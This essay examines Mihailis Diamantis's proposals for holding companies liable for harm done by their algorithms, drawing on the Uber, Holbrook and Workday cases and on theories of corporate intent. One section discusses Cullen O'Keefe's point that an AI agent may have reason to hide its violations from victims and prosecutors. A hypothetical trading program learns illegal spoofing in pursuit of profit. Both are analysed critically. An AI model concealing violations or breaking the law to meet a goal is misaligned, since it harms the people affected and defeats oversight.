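# Treating algorithms as corporate employees: Mihailis Diamantis's model of liability for AI

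## Why might a company escape liability when its algorithm does the harm?

Mihailis Diamantis is a law professor at the University of Iowa who writes about corporate crime. In two law review articles, he considers whether a company is liable when its software turns down loan applicants because of their race, manipulates a share price or runs somebody over. A company is usually liable when an employee does such things on the job. Diamantis thinks that under present American law it often is not liable when an algorithm does them, and he wants judges to remove the difference. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), he proposes a test for when an algorithm's act is also the company's act. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), he proposes a "labor model" that would make a company liable for certain algorithms, which he calls employed algorithms, just as if they were human employees.

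### How a company acts and thinks

Most crimes and many civil wrongs require both a harmful act and a mental state (*mens rea*), such as intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Courts can apply these requirements to a human defendant without a theory of what acting or thinking is. A company has no body or mind, so lawmakers had to decide what would count as a company doing or knowing something.

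Diamantis describes two shortcuts that allowed courts to apply laws written for people to companies. The first was to declare the company a legal person, so that any statute about what "a person" may not do covers companies too. The False Claims Act, for example, makes liable any person who presents a fraudulent claim to the US government, and that includes a company. But courts still had to explain how a company, which has no body or brain, could present a claim or know that it was false. The second shortcut was to borrow *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), an old doctrine that makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Courts use it to treat what those employees do and think as what the company does and thinks. The doctrine is the main example of vicarious liability, which is one person's liability for a wrong done by another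 because of the relationship between them.

A company is liable for an employee's wrongdoing under two conditions, both easy to meet. The employee must be acting within the scope of the job, and courts have held that she can be doing so even while disobeying orders. She must also intend to benefit the employer, though this intent can be secondary to a selfish motive, and the company need not gain anything. Most scholars, including Diamantis, think the doctrine is too generous to plaintiffs and prosecutors when applied to employees. But he defends its basic logic, which is that employers are well placed to train, watch and discipline their staff, and liability gives them a reason to do so.

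Diamantis objects that the doctrine currently counts only a company's employees as part of its "body corporate", his term for whatever a company acts through. Courts also generally look for a single employee who did wrong. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that a bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew, even if no single employee knew all of it, but few other courts have adopted this idea. If each employee is innocent, there is ordinarily no wrongdoing to attribute to the company.

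### Where machine learning breaks the chain

A company does not escape liability just because its employees used software to cause the harm. Diamantis gives the example of rival retailers who sold posters on Amazon Marketplace and agreed to stop competing on price. One programmed its algorithm to find the lowest price offered by any seller outside the conspiracy and set its own price just below it. The other programmed its algorithm to match the first retailer's price. After that, the scheme was largely automated, and the conspirators only spot-checked prices occasionally. The Justice Department had no difficulty bringing criminal charges under existing law, because people had agreed to fix prices and used the code to do it.

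Machine learning is different, in Diamantis's view, because programmers do not write the rules the program follows. They set a goal, feed in test cases and mark each result as a success or failure, and the program adjusts until it does well. Nobody can list in advance everything the finished program will do, and often it is impossible to tell how it works by reading it.

When a program injures someone, a prosecutor may find no guilty employee. The program may have drawn a conclusion from its data that no careful engineer would have foreseen, so everyone did their job properly. Or the code may be flawed, but a large team produced it, and each member's contribution was necessary but not sufficient for the harm. Or the company may have bought or leased the program from another firm. Suing that firm helps only if its employees made a mistake, and the harm may have come from an unlucky interaction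 between one company's program, a second company's way of using it and a third company's hardware. Diamantis calls the result the algorithmic accountability gap, meaning harms caused by an algorithm for which the law holds no one answerable.

The argument that a company might escape liability rests mostly on cases where its staff are innocent. Diamantis observes that large organizations divided up work, and so blurred individual blame, long before they had algorithms. Buying software from a supplier often just changes whom to sue. But if nobody was at fault, a doctrine that works by passing someone's fault on to the company cannot make it liable.

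How often a company escapes liability depends on the kind of fault the law requires. In *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (2019), Diamantis says that respondeat superior suffices where an employee designed the algorithm to break the law. It may also help where recklessness or negligence is enough for liability and an engineer was careless. But it can fall short under the many important corporate statutes that require purpose or knowledge. For example, a lender's automated platform might approve mortgages in a racially skewed pattern that nobody asked for, a trading algorithm might trade on inside information, or competing retailers' pricing algorithms might arrive at the same inflated price without any agreement between people. A plaintiff who had every email and every line of code could still lose, because nobody had the mental state the statute requires. *AI accountability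 from the outside in*, a later working paper on corporate liability, likewise argues that rules requiring knowledge or intent are vulnerable because AI can do harm without any human or corporate actor having the required state of mind.

### Two deaths

Diamantis opens the 2021 article with two cases of a different kind. Both involve a death, and both look rather different now that more of the legal record is available.

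One night in March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Her family settled with Uber that month, and the following year prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Diamantis sees the case as a clear example of the gap in liability. He argues that no legally responsible human was driving, the algorithm could not be responsible because it is not a person, and everyone overlooked the remaining candidate, Uber. He points to a misdemeanor that Uber arguably committed under Arizona law, driving a vehicle "in reckless disregard for the safety of persons." To convict Uber of it directly, a court would have to accept that Uber was driving.

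The car did have a human behind the wheel: Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's backup driver, whose job was to monitor it. Diamantis remarks in a footnote about her that people who supervise self-driving cars predictably lose attention. In *Who Pays for AI Injury?*, a blog post of May 2020, he wrote that prosecutors had charged no one, but that September they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, had named a failure on her part as the main cause of the crash, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). She first pleaded not guilty, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as BusinessLIVE (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the offense becomes a misdemeanor if she completes her probation, according to KTNV's *Backup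 driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

The law did hold someone responsible, and she was the person with the least say in how the car worked. That may well be unjust, and Diamantis quotes an Uber insider who thought the company had dodged the blame. But respondeat superior requires a culpable act by someone working for the company, and hers was one, so a lack of human wrongdoing can't explain why prosecutors didn't charge Uber. The civil settlement is harder to interpret. Diamantis attributes its speed to public relations, but a company whose lawyers expected to lose would probably also settle quickly.

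Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at the Ventra Ionia car-parts plant in Michigan. In July 2015 she was working in one section of a production line when a robot from the neighboring section entered and tried to load a trailer-hitch assembly into a fixture that already held one. The robot crushed her head. Her husband sued five companies in 2017. According to Courthouse News's account of the complaint, three of them (FANUC, Nachi and Lincoln Electric) had made the robots, and the other two (Flex-N-Gate and Prodomax) had helped to install them. Diamantis stresses that the husband could not simply allege that one of the defendants had killed his wife, and had to look for an earlier negligent act.

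Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, a timeline of the coverage, shows that one robot maker left the suit in August 2019 because none of its machines were involved. Flex-N-Gate left in September 2021, two months after Diamantis's article appeared, because state law blocked the negligence claims against it. The timeline gives no later ruling and no outcome for Prodomax. Diamantis's 2020 post says the suit had been dismissed, but his 2021 article correctly describes it as ongoing. Part of the delay came from a dispute over whether a Michigan court could hear a claim against FANUC's Japanese parent, which Bloomberg Law's *‘Killer Robot’ Suit Awaits Ruling on Japanese Maker* (2018) described. Suing the wrong manufacturer and suing a foreign one are old problems that would also have arisen over a faulty crane.

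There was also human fault. Federal safety inspectors determined that the plant was not using lockout, which means cutting a machine's power and securing the switch before anyone works on it. They fined the employer $7,000, according to Food Manufacturing's *Widower sues equipment manufacturers*. Diamantis allows one situation in which ordinary respondeat superior might make the employer liable. If no company had the power to monitor or stop the robot, the employee who approved its use without those safeguards would have caused the death. The husband did not sue the employer, but workers' compensation law is a likelier reason for that than anything about algorithms. In American states, it generally bars negligence suits against one's own employer. The accident also does not look much like a case of machine learning. FindLaw describes the robot as attempting to do what it was designed to do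 while Holbrook's head was in the way.

*Robot hazards* (2018) describes an older case from Michigan, where a robot killed a worker in 1979. A jury found that the manufacturer had not put enough care into the design, and the family won $10 million. Even then, families could recover damages for a death caused by a robot if they could show who had been careless.

Foreseeability and causation are getting harder to prove. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) gives the example of a robot used by a company that provides educational services. If the robot goes on learning after delivery, a court may doubt that its maker or user could have foreseen what it did. Either way, the victim needs an expert to analyze the design and connect, for example, a failure of detection to a particular decision, and a clear causal link will be very difficult to establish. This is a serious obstacle, and a family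 that cannot afford experts may have no practical way to hold the company liable. But the problem is one of evidence, and a change in the rules of evidence, such as shifting the burden of proof onto the company, could remedy it. The deaths of Herzberg and Holbrook are examples of this problem. The mortgage platform and the pricing algorithms are much better illustrations of a gap in the law itself, though when Diamantis wrote in 2021 no antitrust case had yet alleged collusion by algorithms alone.

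### Does the gap reward automation?

Diamantis also thinks the gap will widen because it gives companies a reason to automate. If a company is liable for its loan officers but not for its lending software, replacing the officers with software removes a legal risk as well as their salaries. He expects companies to automate even where it would not otherwise be profitable, and he warned in 2019 that they would do so before anyone had tested the software properly. *Employed Algorithms* later claimed that some corporations had already discovered the loophole and were rapidly automating to limit their liability.

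It is economically plausible that escaping liability encourages companies to automate, but the evidence is thin. When Diamantis makes the claim in 2021, he cites a remark by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about not wanting a commercial race to the bottom, which isn't specifically about liability. Companies are certainly automating. Tara Brady's post on the labor model cites a 2025 survey in which almost 40% of companies aimed to replace parts of their workforce with AI. But lower costs would explain that even if the law of agency gave companies no incentive to automate.

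Recent litigation gives companies some reason to doubt that automation will protect them from liability. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million over a crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, according to Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* (2025). In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle with the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after a chatbot had allegedly encouraged him to, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement set no legal precedent, and both cases concern products offered to the public, where victims can sue under product liability law. Diamantis thinks someone harmed by a bank's in-house software cannot, and his prediction is mostly about that kind of harm,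 which these cases don't address.

Diamantis's argument also has an internal tension, because the premature automation that worries him most is the kind existing law is best able to reach. When a company rushes out an untested algorithm to save money, some manager has decided to do it. That decision looks negligent, and respondeat superior can already attribute a manager's negligence to the company. The company can then be held liable, at least where negligence is enough for liability and the victim can prove it. The incentive to automate is strongest where the law requires knowledge or purpose, because a company may then do better if its staff know as little as possible about what the software is doing.

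### Why not hold the algorithm liable?

Lawmakers could supply a missing defendant by making sophisticated algorithms legal persons, as some scholars have proposed. Diamantis rejects the idea mainly on practical grounds. Congress would have to rework the law drastically, and it passes little legislation. It is also far from clear that algorithms meet the conditions for being persons, or ever will. Finally, a judgment against an algorithm would have no effect, because it can't be jailed and has no money to pay damages.

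Diamantis also worries that algorithms made into legal persons could gain rights, as legal persons with duties tend to do. The people who first made corporations legal persons could hardly have guessed that corporations would one day win Supreme Court cases on religious freedom and political speech. A corporation is already a legal person, has money, and answers for what others do on its behalf. Under his proposal, an algorithm would be to the company roughly what a hand is to a person, who can do wrong with it without anyone treating the hand as a separate culprit.

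## When does an algorithm count as a company's employee?

If a company can act through software, courts need a way to tell which software's actions count as the company's. The rules for employees don't provide one because, as Diamantis points out, an algorithm has no employment and so can't act within its scope, and has no mind and so can't intend to benefit anyone. So in 2021 he turned to the reasons judges had given for those rules, which are that employers control what their staff do and profit from it. He built one account of corporate action on control and another on benefit, decided that each alone would make companies liable too often, and combined them.

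### Control and prevention

On the control account, the purpose of liability is to prevent harm, so the threat of it helps only if it falls on someone who can do something about the harm. A company usually knows more about its own operations than anyone else and has the most power to change them, but supervision costs money, and without the threat the company will tend to supervise too little. On this reasoning, a company acts through anything whose effects it substantially controls. Diamantis accepts that this would include its organizational structure and culture as well as its staff and software.

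Nothing can guarantee that a machine-learning program will always comply with the law, but a company can make violations less likely. It can choose the training data carefully, test the program before release, audit it afterwards, and add a layer of code that checks for compliance while the program runs. It can also shut the program down, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay after it posted racist tweets.

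For employees, courts can treat the job itself as a sign of control, since an employer who can promote or dismiss a worker can generally train and discipline her too. No single relationship shows control of an algorithm in the same way, because different companies may design the program, own it, use it, own the hardware, and monitor and update it. Diamantis would therefore have courts look directly at a company's power to design the algorithm, shut it down, modify it and override its decisions. No single power is decisive, but the more of them a company has, the more control it has. A company can also hold a power indirectly, if it has enough legal or economic influence to make another company act. Several companies may control the same algorithm at once.

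Diamantis argues that a test based on control alone would make companies liable for too much. A social media company, for example, may have designed its platform and be able to change it, take it down and override anything it does. It would have all four of these powers even while users sent offensive messages, infringed copyrights or stole identities. He thinks that if the company supervises the platform responsibly, making it pay for what those users do would be unfair and would not prevent any further harm. He also worries about the effect on innovation, and credits part of America's lead in social media to the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

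### Benefit and fairness

On the benefits account, a company acts through any mechanism from which it claims substantial productive benefits. The argument for this is fairness. When a company pays a fine, the loss falls on its shareholders, employees and creditors, most of whom did nothing wrong and could not have prevented the harm. Diamantis thinks this can still be fair, because the same people gain when the company does well. Likewise, a company that profits from its employees' work should bear the cost of the injuries that work causes. He concedes in a footnote that the argument suits shareholders best, since the employees who collect big bonuses in good years probably also have the safest jobs in bad years.

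Benefiting from an algorithm isn't enough to make it a company's employee either, as web search shows. Diamantis cites estimates that Google makes between about $10 and $359 from each user, while some economists think the average user values search services at $17,500. Users therefore get most of the value. But if Google's search engine gave people illegal access to copyrighted material, it would make little sense to hold the innocent businesses that search with Google liable and let its parent company, Alphabet, go free.

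### Requiring both

Under the beneficial-control account, an algorithm's act is the company's act only if the company both substantially controls the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it. Diamantis argues that respondeat superior already works roughly this way. It requires an employee to act within the scope of her job, which is a rough proxy for control, and to intend to benefit her employer, which is a rough proxy for benefit. He expects control and benefit to coincide usually, because companies try to profit from whatever they control and discard what they can't profit from.

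The model now gives the right result in the search engine example. A business that uses Google can't redesign it or shut it down, so Google's acts aren't the business's acts. The platform example is harder. Diamantis says the platform fails the benefits condition, assuming the company isn't profiting from the illegal use. But he defined the condition in terms of benefits from the mechanism, and a social media company plainly benefits from its platform. If courts instead asked about profit from the harmful use, the social media company would avoid liability, but so would Uber, which gained nothing from hitting a pedestrian. A better reason for excusing the company is that the user did the harm and the software only carried the post. That reason would not excuse a company whose own ranking software promoted the harmful post to millions of people.

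### Uber and Ventra Ionia

Diamantis has no doubt that Uber benefited from its self-driving software and that Ventra Ionia, Wanda Holbrook's employer, benefited from its robots. Uber also seems to have had every kind of control over its software. It designed, monitored and modified the software, and could shut it down or override it. Diamantis infers the power to override from the backup drivers Uber put behind the wheel. Uber could therefore override the car through Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver whom prosecutors charged instead of the company. Under this test, a court could say that Uber was driving when the car killed Elaine Herzberg. To convict Uber, the court would still need to find the mental state that the offense requires.

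The result for Ventra Ionia is uncertain. The company does not seem to have designed the robot, and the public record does not show whether the company could modify the robot, or could have shut it down or overridden it "when it attacked". If the company could do none of these things, Diamantis would not treat the robot's act as Ventra Ionia's. He would look instead to the company that designed or made the robot, or to any other company able to monitor, update and stop it.

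Diamantis seems to apply a stricter standard to Ventra Ionia than to Uber. To show that Uber could shut its software down, he cites its decision to suspend all its self-driving tests after the crash. That shows a general ability to stop the software, not an ability to stop it in the final second. Ventra Ionia very likely had that general ability too, since safety inspectors faulted the plant for not locking out the power before maintenance. The general ability also matters more for prevention, because companies mostly prevent harm in advance. The case against Ventra Ionia is therefore probably stronger than he suggests.

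Diamantis's fallback, treating the robot's maker as the employer, may also fail. A manufacturer that sells a robot outright profits from the sale, while the plant profits from running it. If a court decided that the sale price was not a benefit claimed from the algorithm, the maker might control the algorithm while only the plant benefited from it. Neither company would then meet the test, leaving the gap in liability that he designed it to close.

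### The labor model

In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis draws on existing functional definitions of an employee to define an employed algorithm as one that a company substantially controls and substantially benefits from. When such an algorithm does something criminal or injures someone, the company would be liable "just as if" a human employee had done the same. Plaintiffs and prosecutors could then rely on the liability rules that courts already apply to employees.

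A functional definition of employment depends on how the parties work together, not on what their contract calls the arrangement. Diamantis's 2021 article cites a Virginia case that distinguishes employees from independent contractors by four factors: selection, payment, the power to dismiss and the power to control the work. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, defines an employee as an agent whose principal (the party the agent acts for) controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. A company's relationship with its software fits these descriptions fairly well. The company selects the program, can get rid of it, and often controls how it works. But nobody pays a program wages, and the judges who developed these definitions had people in mind.

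This approach is attractive to courts because judges created respondeat superior and could extend it without waiting for Congress. But Diamantis considers the doctrine too broad. In 2021 he addressed that concern by using the beneficial-control account only to determine what a company did, leaving its state of mind to some better theory. He could no longer rely on that limit if courts applied all the employee rules to algorithms, as the phrase "just as if" suggests.

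### Several companies and one algorithm

A lawsuit over hiring software is the best real test of these ideas so far. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants through a platform sold by Workday. He was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argued that a vendor doing part of an employer's hiring was such an agent.

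Before ruling on this, the court asked the parties whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly supplied software that screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, quotes the question. The hypothetical is very like the algorithmic accountability gap, since the employers might know nothing about the screening and the vendor might not count as an employer.

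In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California let the agency theory proceed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* As she read the complaint, Workday's software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than only applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way." According to Chang, she also observed that the discrimination statutes do not distinguish between delegating a task to an automated agent and to a live human one.

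The judge's remark is very sympathetic to Diamantis's proposal, but the ruling supports it only in part. Lin treated Workday, a company that can be sued, as the agent, rather than its algorithm. She was also interpreting statutes that mention agents, so her reasoning may not apply to laws that don't. The claims of intentional discrimination failed, and only the disparate-impact claims survived, which allege that a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent. The case therefore does not test his proposal under laws that require knowledge or purpose, where the liability gap is widest.

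Under the labor model, Workday would probably count as an employer of its software, since it supplies and updates the software and earns money from it. The hiring companies are harder to classify, because they benefit by saving on recruiters but can't inspect the rules the software uses to rank people. Chang argues that under agency law a right to control is enough, even if nobody exercises it, and that hiring companies keep such a right because they can cancel the contract, disable or reconfigure features, audit the results and override individual decisions.

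If courts read Diamantis's control condition in the same way, both Workday and its customers would count as the algorithm's employers. That seems sensible, because Workday can repair a biased program and a customer can stop relying on it. But most businesses can cancel the software they rent and ignore its output. If that much control is "substantial", a customer will nearly always be liable along with its supplier, and even a business that searches with Google seems less safe from liability.

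The court has still not decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to sue as a group, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law and a claim that its software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in their work history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. On November 10, 2026, it asked her to break up the group of older applicants and to refuse to certify broader classes that could include millions of applicants. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

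Workday's latest arguments would work just as well against a plaintiff relying on Diamantis. The company describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenged". It says two different companies built the three disputed features, each customer turns them on and configures them, and recruiters decide whom to reject. It argues that a court could therefore judge agency only job by job. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software. If control varies with each customer's settings, a court applying the beneficial-control account might have to examine thousands of configurations.

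### How much is "substantial"?

Diamantis admits that his test would be expensive to apply. The parties would have to gather evidence about who can change a program and who earns what from it, and a judge or jury would have to decide whether the control and the benefits were substantial. Companies would struggle to predict which programs they would be liable for.

A bright-line rule would be cheaper to apply than a vague standard. For example, a legislature could make a company liable whenever it can modify an algorithm and earns more than a fixed sum from it. Diamantis replies that companies would divide up powers and revenues to stay just outside the rule while keeping effective control, and that new technology would soon make the rule obsolete. He adds that the law already uses vague standards. Injury suits depend on "proximate" causation, and the law against foreign bribery requires accounting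 controls that give "reasonable assurances".

Diamantis is right about the risk of gaming. A company could easily transfer the formal power to modify a program to a subsidiary, and his rule that indirect power counts is a good answer to that. But a rich defendant can also exploit a vague standard by making it slow and expensive to satisfy. After nearly four years, the parties in *Mobley* are still arguing about who built, configured and used the software. Companies hold most of the evidence on such questions, so much of the burden of a vague standard falls on the victim.

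It might help if courts presumed that a company controls any algorithm it uses in its business unless the company proves otherwise. The companies that signed the contracts would then have to untangle them. Diamantis also wants his test to apply in criminal cases, but the presumption would be harder to justify there, where prosecutors normally have to prove every element of the offense and vagueness is most objectionable.

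### Should the software obey the law itself?

Cullen O'Keefe (2022), in *Law-Following AI 4*, objects to relying on vicarious liability at all. He argues that if an AI agent tries to benefit its principal, and takes into account that the principal must pay for harm the agent does, it has a reason to avoid the harm. But it has the same reason to avoid detection, which a sufficiently intelligent agent may often find easier. The agent would also be less constrained than a human employee, who remains personally liable even when her employer is liable too. O'Keefe also notes that scholars, including Diamantis, still disagree about whether and how vicarious liability applies to AI.

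The argument he finds most decisive is that an agent must judge whether an action would be illegal before it can estimate its principal's liability. If it can do that, its designers could have it treat illegality as a reason not to act, and leave out the estimate of what the principal would pay. An agent that followed the law directly would gain nothing by hiding an illegal act, because hiding it reduces the principal's expected liability but doesn't make the act legal.

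This is a strong argument about how to design an AI agent, but it is not much of an argument against making companies liable. O'Keefe asks what should influence the agent's decisions, whereas Diamantis mostly wants to influence the company's decisions about design, testing and monitoring. The owner of a program that scores loan applications can test it for bias even if the program doesn't reason about law at all. Companies need some reason to pay for law-following AI, and liability would give them one. If the AI breaks the law anyway, the victim needs somebody to sue. O'Keefe allows that giving principals an incentive to constrain their AI seems important.

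His point about evasion is a stronger objection. Liability deters a company only to the extent that victims and prosecutors can discover the harm and trace it to the company. An agent that was good at hiding its violations would protect its employer from lawsuits, and the employer might prefer not to examine its conduct closely. Human employees also hide violations, but a company could more easily make a thousand copies of an agent that hides them well.

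### Algorithms that no company controls

Diamantis acknowledges that his test is limited by its assumption that a company is behind every significant algorithm. In 2021, he thought this was true and would remain true for the foreseeable future. But he mentions predictions of algorithms that will form and run themselves, with nobody controlling or benefiting from them. The beneficial-control account would help little with those, because there would be no company or person to hold liable in the algorithm's place. He would leave that problem until it arises, and allows that making algorithms legal persons may seem less far-fetched by then.

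A more ordinary version of the problem arises when a company gives its code away. The developer controlled the program's design, but it may be unable to shut down or modify other people's copies and may earn nothing from them. If another company runs a copy in its business, that company will usually have enough control and benefit to count as the employer. If the user is a private individual, there is no corporate employer under the labor model, and the victim has to sue the user under ordinary negligence law, even though the user may have no money.

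## Where does fault come from if no employee did wrong?

Suppose a court accepts that Uber was driving when its car killed Elaine Herzberg. The Arizona misdemeanor also requires "reckless disregard" for safety, and the beneficial-control account does not help a prosecutor prove that. Diamantis intended this limit. He explains that lawyers usually use "action" to mean a mere movement, without implying anything about the actor's mental state. A court can therefore decide whose movement it was before deciding whether anyone was at fault. His 2021 test identifies the companies that might be liable, and the prosecutor or plaintiff must then prove the required mental state, which matters most in criminal cases.

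Diamantis separated acts from fault for two reasons. He wanted a better measure of corporate fault than respondeat superior, under which a rogue employee's intent makes the company guilty even if the employee evaded a reasonable compliance program. He also did not want a company to be liable for every harm its algorithms cause, no matter how careful the company was.

Diamantis's labor model seems to put acts and fault back together, since the company would be liable "just as if" the algorithm were a human employee. But under the rules for employees, courts find a company's intent by finding an employee's intent, and Diamantis wrote in 2019 that algorithms have no independent mental states. Read literally, the model gives a court no mental state to attribute to the company when the law requires knowledge or purpose. For the model to apply to those laws, "just as if" would have to mean that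 the court also supplies a mental state, presumably the one a human employee would have had while doing the same thing.

### Inferring intent from behavior

Diamantis had proposed a rule of this kind before he wrote about acts. Courts would treat a company that uses algorithms in roles employees used to fill as having the same mental states as a company that behaves the same way through employees. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he supports the idea with the "extended mind thesis", a theory from philosophy and cognitive science that a mind includes any system that sufficiently assists thought. A person's mind could then include her Rolodex or calculator, and a company could "know" what is on its servers and "intend" what its automated systems decide.

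Courts would work out a company's mental state the same way they already work out a person's. A jury can't look inside a defendant's head, so it considers what would best explain her behavior. In *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), Diamantis argues that companies don't need a fundamentally different procedure. He proposes "inference to the best explanation from acts and surrounding circumstances," as quoted in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

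At an invented trading firm, engineers train a program to maximize profit. The program learns to place large orders to buy, wait while other traders push the price up, sell at the higher price, and cancel the large orders before anyone can fill them. It does this 4,000 times in three months, and nobody at the firm planned it or noticed it. American commodities law forbids this practice, known as spoofing, but only if the trader already intends to cancel the order when placing it. When prosecutors charged the trader Michael Coscia with spoofing, they relied on what he and his programmer said about the design of his software. But the engineers at the invented firm could truthfully testify that they had built their program to make money.

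If a human trader had canceled large orders 4,000 times, each time just after selling, a jury would conclude that she had meant to cancel them all along. Under Diamantis's approach, a court could draw the same conclusion about the firm. That would close the gap in liability, but the inference is not quite the same. We already know that a human trader has intentions, and the jury only has to work out which ones. The best explanation of the program's behavior is that training rewarded it, so to find that the firm intended to cancel the orders, the court has to decide to count such behavior as intent.

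Courts could reasonably decide that, since they already count an employee's intent as the company's. But it would weaken the protection Diamantis wanted by separating acts from fault, because the 4,000 canceled orders would prove both. A firm that had tested its program carefully could be treated as having the same mental state as a firm that had planned the scheme.

The surrounding circumstances might distinguish the two firms. If the exchange had complained after a week and the firm had let the program run, the case for intent would be much stronger. But a manager would then have ignored the complaint, and ordinary respondeat superior might be enough. Behavior can also be ambiguous, since honest traders cancel many orders too, and a human trader can at least explain why she did. A court can also infer much less from a single event, such as the crash that killed Herzberg, than from 4,000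 trades.

### Comparing companies and judging their cultures

Diamantis mentions two other theories of corporate fault that courts could combine with his test. Under one, which William Laufer set out in a 1994 article, the court imagines an average company similar to the defendant in size, complexity, function and structure. If that company would have had the mental state in question while doing the same illegal thing in the same circumstances, the court attributes that mental state to the defendant.

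A court would compare the trading firm with similar firms that run similar programs. If most of them monitor canceled orders, an average firm would have noticed 4,000 cancellations, and the court could find that the trading firm knew what was happening. Intent would be harder to find, because an average firm might well discover the pattern only after the trades. Laufer's test also works badly when a whole industry adopts a new kind of program and nobody monitors it, because the average firm is then ignorant and each firm can rely on the ignorance of the others.

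Pamela Bucy proposed in 1991 that prosecutors should have to prove that a company's culture, which she calls its ethos, encouraged its agents to commit the crime. A prosecutor would look at whether the trading firm's managers rewarded profit however it was earned, ignored their compliance staff, or discouraged questions about the program. People ordinarily blame organizations in much the same way. But Bucy was thinking of human agents, who pick up a company's attitudes from their bosses. With software, the prosecutor would have to show how the ethos affected the program, perhaps by showing that the engineers had rewarded it for profit and set no penalty for breaking market rules.

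If a firm had a good culture and its program learned to spoof anyway, a court applying Bucy's test would acquit the firm. That result is hard to call unjust, but it leaves no one answerable for the harm, which was Diamantis's original complaint. His own method has the opposite problem, since it allows a court to convict a company that did nothing blameworthy. A court that wants to punish only real corporate fault will have to accept that no one is criminally liable for some of the harms algorithms cause.

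### What could the company have found out?

Knowledge may be easier to attribute to a company than intent, because companies store so much information. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, builds on the same philosophical thesis as Diamantis and tries to make corporate knowledge measurable. On this view, how well a company knows a fact depends on how quickly its systems can establish the fact and how reliable they are. For each procedure the company could use, the score is

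(1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + expected time ÷ reference time).

The reference time depends on the context. If the steps of a procedure have independent errors, multiplying their reliabilities gives the reliability of the whole procedure. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available procedure, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold that reflects the legal standard and the stakes.

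Suppose the trading firm can search its order logs for spoofing in one minute, and the reference time is an hour. The search has a 5% error rate and the step that checks its results has a 2% error rate, so the reliability is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. Dividing by 1 + 1/60 gives a score of about 0.92. If staff had to read the logs by hand for 99 hours, the score would be below 0.01 even with the same reliability. With a threshold of 0.8, the firm knows about the spoofing in the first case but not the second.

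But in both cases nobody looked. The score measures what the firm could have found out, which is closer to constructive knowledge, the legal term for what a defendant ought to have known. Perrier applies the framework to that standard too, and to recklessness and wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding the truth). It seems most useful for wilful blindness, since a firm that suspected something and declined to run a one-minute search has little excuse. As a measure of actual knowledge, it favors prosecutors too much, because a company would be treated as knowing countless facts that nobody had any reason to look up. Better search tools would also increase what the company is treated as knowing, which might discourage it from buying them. Even a perfect score would show only that the firm knew about the canceled orders, not that it intended to cancel them.

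### Is the algorithm an employee or part of the firm?

Brady, in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, objects to treating AI as an employee. Respondeat superior requires an intent to benefit the company, which she argues software cannot have in a human sense. Software executes instructions and optimizes toward programmed goals. A human employee may depart from what the company designed, but an AI system is an extension of that design, so she thinks it is misleading to call its misconduct the work of a rogue employee. She would treat AI as "a structural extension of the firm itself".

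Diamantis had already said much the same of his 2021 proposal, under which algorithms "become an extension of the corporate person, not persons in their own right." He also replaced the employee's intent to benefit the company with the benefits the company claims from the algorithm, so his test never requires software to intend anything. Brady's objection is stronger against the later label "employed algorithm", which could lead courts to look for an intention that isn't there. But her own description doesn't fit machine learning well, because the trading program found a strategy nobody had designed, and a company that rents its software may have designed none of it.

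Treating the program as part of the firm doesn't supply a mental state either. Brady points out that courts have combined what different employees know, and suggests that they could include AI systems in the same way. In the trading case, an engineer might know that the program's orders were large enough to move prices, while the program's logs recorded that it always canceled them. Combined, this information would cover the whole scheme. But few courts have accepted this approach even for human employees, and it works only for knowledge. It can't establish an intent to cancel the orders if the engineer wanted only a profit, because the program has no intentions to add.

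### Looking for fault in the design

Courts could instead examine how the company built the program. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose using three observable features of an AI system as evidence about the people and companies behind it. The system's goals stand in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes stands in for foresight, and its safeguards show how much care its makers took. The evidence would include the reward function used in training, logged warnings and risk scores, content filters, and records of adversarial testing.

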